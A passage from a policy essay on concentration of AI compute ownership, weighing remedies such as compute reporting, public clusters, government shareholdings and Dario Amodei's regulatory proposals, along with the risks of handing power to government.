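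The federal government requires annual reports on the ownership and size of every American power plant that is connected to the grid and has a capacity of at least 1 megawatt. But a plant that supplies a single data center and has no grid connection may be exempt.

A useful report on chips would have to separate ownership from use. The compute a company can use is

$$U = O + L_{\text{in}} - L_{\text{out}},$$

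where *O* is the compute it owns, *L*<sub>in</sub> is what it rents from others and *L*<sub>out</sub> is what it rents to them. While Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, the site adds nothing to the compute SpaceX can use. The report would also need to include chips made in-house, how fast they are, and whether they are installed or waiting for electricity. To show how control might change, it would need to cover reservations of future output, the dates when rentals end, and any promise by a supplier not to serve others.

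Companies would object that such reports reveal their plans. Publishing the reports could also weaken competition, because rivals that know one another's capacity can more easily avoid competing. A regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only totals. Reporting is probably the cheapest of these remedies and would make the others more accurate, but it doesn't restrict what companies do.

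### Public chips and public shares

A government can also own infrastructure, so that developers have another supplier. Government-owned wartime aluminum plants helped end Alcoa's monopoly. Marciniak argues that competition policy also needs public research capacity, because universities otherwise depend on the companies whose claims they are trying to test. California's act also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

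The public machines planned so far are small by the standards of frontier developers. If each of the 100,000 processors in Solstice, the Department of Energy's supercomputer, equals two and a half H100s, Solstice would equal about 1.6% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. It would be very useful for independent research, but could not replace Google or Amazon as a supplier to Anthropic, which used nearly five times as much compute as Solstice would provide. A much larger public cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars and, during a shortage, would take chips from other buyers.

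A simpler option is for the government to buy shares in a company. The US government's stake in Intel gives the public part of any profits, but little control. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the government loses money if Intel's customers move to a competitor, and it also decides which mergers to block and which factories to subsidise.

### Amodei's proposals

One of the most prominent plans for regulating frontier developers barely addresses ownership. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for a law. Developers would assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The law would also govern the pace of frontier AI generally and put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, under which a developer might have to wait 60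 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh.

None of the five principles covers ownership of chips, fabs or power plants, but the speed limit could affect their value. If a developer three months ahead had to wait three months, a rival whose weaker model didn't trigger the rule could catch up. Extra chips would then give the leader less of a head start. But the leader could use the wait to run more copies of its existing model for customers, and spend the income on reserving more chips. A government would struggle to enforce a limit on training without knowing where the large clusters are, so a law setting one would probably lead to some reporting of compute.

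Amodei's earlier essay included one measure directly about hardware, maintaining controls on chip exports to China. These controls affect which countries get chips, but they don't stop a few American companies from owning most of the chips that aren't sold to China, and may leave those companies more to buy.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has got its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks had already criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic's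 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

Sacks seems to be right about that threshold. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour this costs about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the cost will be below $6 million in five years. The paperwork would also burden small companies more. Compliance costs of $50 million a year are 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million.

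Congress could fix this by raising the threshold over time or exempting small companies. California, for example, reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The rules would bind Anthropic too, and it has begun to follow some of them voluntarily, which is some evidence that Amodei is sincere. But a leading company can gain from a rule that slows everyone, because the rule may preserve its lead. A speed limit on only the most capable models would disadvantage Anthropic more than one that applied equally to all developers, so the details of a bill would be better evidence of whom it favors than its author's motives.

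### Moving power to the government

A rule strong enough to restrain an AI company could give a government dangerous power over AI. If an agency had to approve every large data center, a president could pressure it to favour loyal companies and delay critics. The Department of War's unlawful retaliation against Anthropic suggests this danger is real. A government also has police and an army, so it may be more dangerous than a company with the same concentrated power over AI.

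One reply is that doing nothing could also end in state control. In the Philadelphia bank case, the Supreme Court warned that weak competition in banking might lead to more regulation. It called competition the only alternative to "cartelization or governmental regimentation" of much of the economy. If officials keep several AI suppliers in business now, they may not need to supervise or seize a single dominant one later.

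The remedies also differ in how much power they give officials. Under an access rule, officials would set prices and divide up chips for as long as the rule lasted. Under separation, they would make a few very large decisions and then supervise much less. Reporting gives officials information they could leak or misuse, but no say over who gets chips. Public ownership gives them the chips themselves, so it needs the strongest protection against abuse, such as an independent board that allocates computing time by published criteria. Courts can enforce such limits only if officials obey the rulings, and appeals may be too slow for such a fast-moving industry.

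Strong rules can also protect companies that are already dominant. A notice requirement for new fabs would burden SpaceX but not TSMC, which built most of its fabs long ago. Akimitsu cites the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, who regard capture by incumbents as the main threat to open markets. A legislature can reduce this danger by applying a rule to existing holdings as well as new ones, as Congress did with the utilities in 1935. But large companies can afford to lobby for exceptions, and they will have more money to do so if the legislature waits.

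A rule can also outlive the problem it was meant to solve. The 1935 act stayed in force for 70 years, long after Congress had begun opening the electricity industry to new producers. Limits on reserving chips could expire automatically once the shortage ended, but a company that expected this might simply wait until they did.
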